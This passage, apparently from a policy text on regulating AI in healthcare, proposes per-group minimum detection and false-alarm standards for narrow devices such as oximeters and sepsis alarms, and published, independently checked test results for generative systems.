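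Minimum standards are most practical for narrow devices with a measurable task, such as an oximeter or a sepsis alarm. Regulators could set a minimum detection rate for each group and a maximum false alarm rate, and let hospitals choose an operating point within those limits. Such limits are much harder to set for a generative system that answers thousands of kinds of question. For these systems, the law could at least require suppliers to publish their own minimum standards before testing, report the results for each group and under attack, and let an independent body check them.
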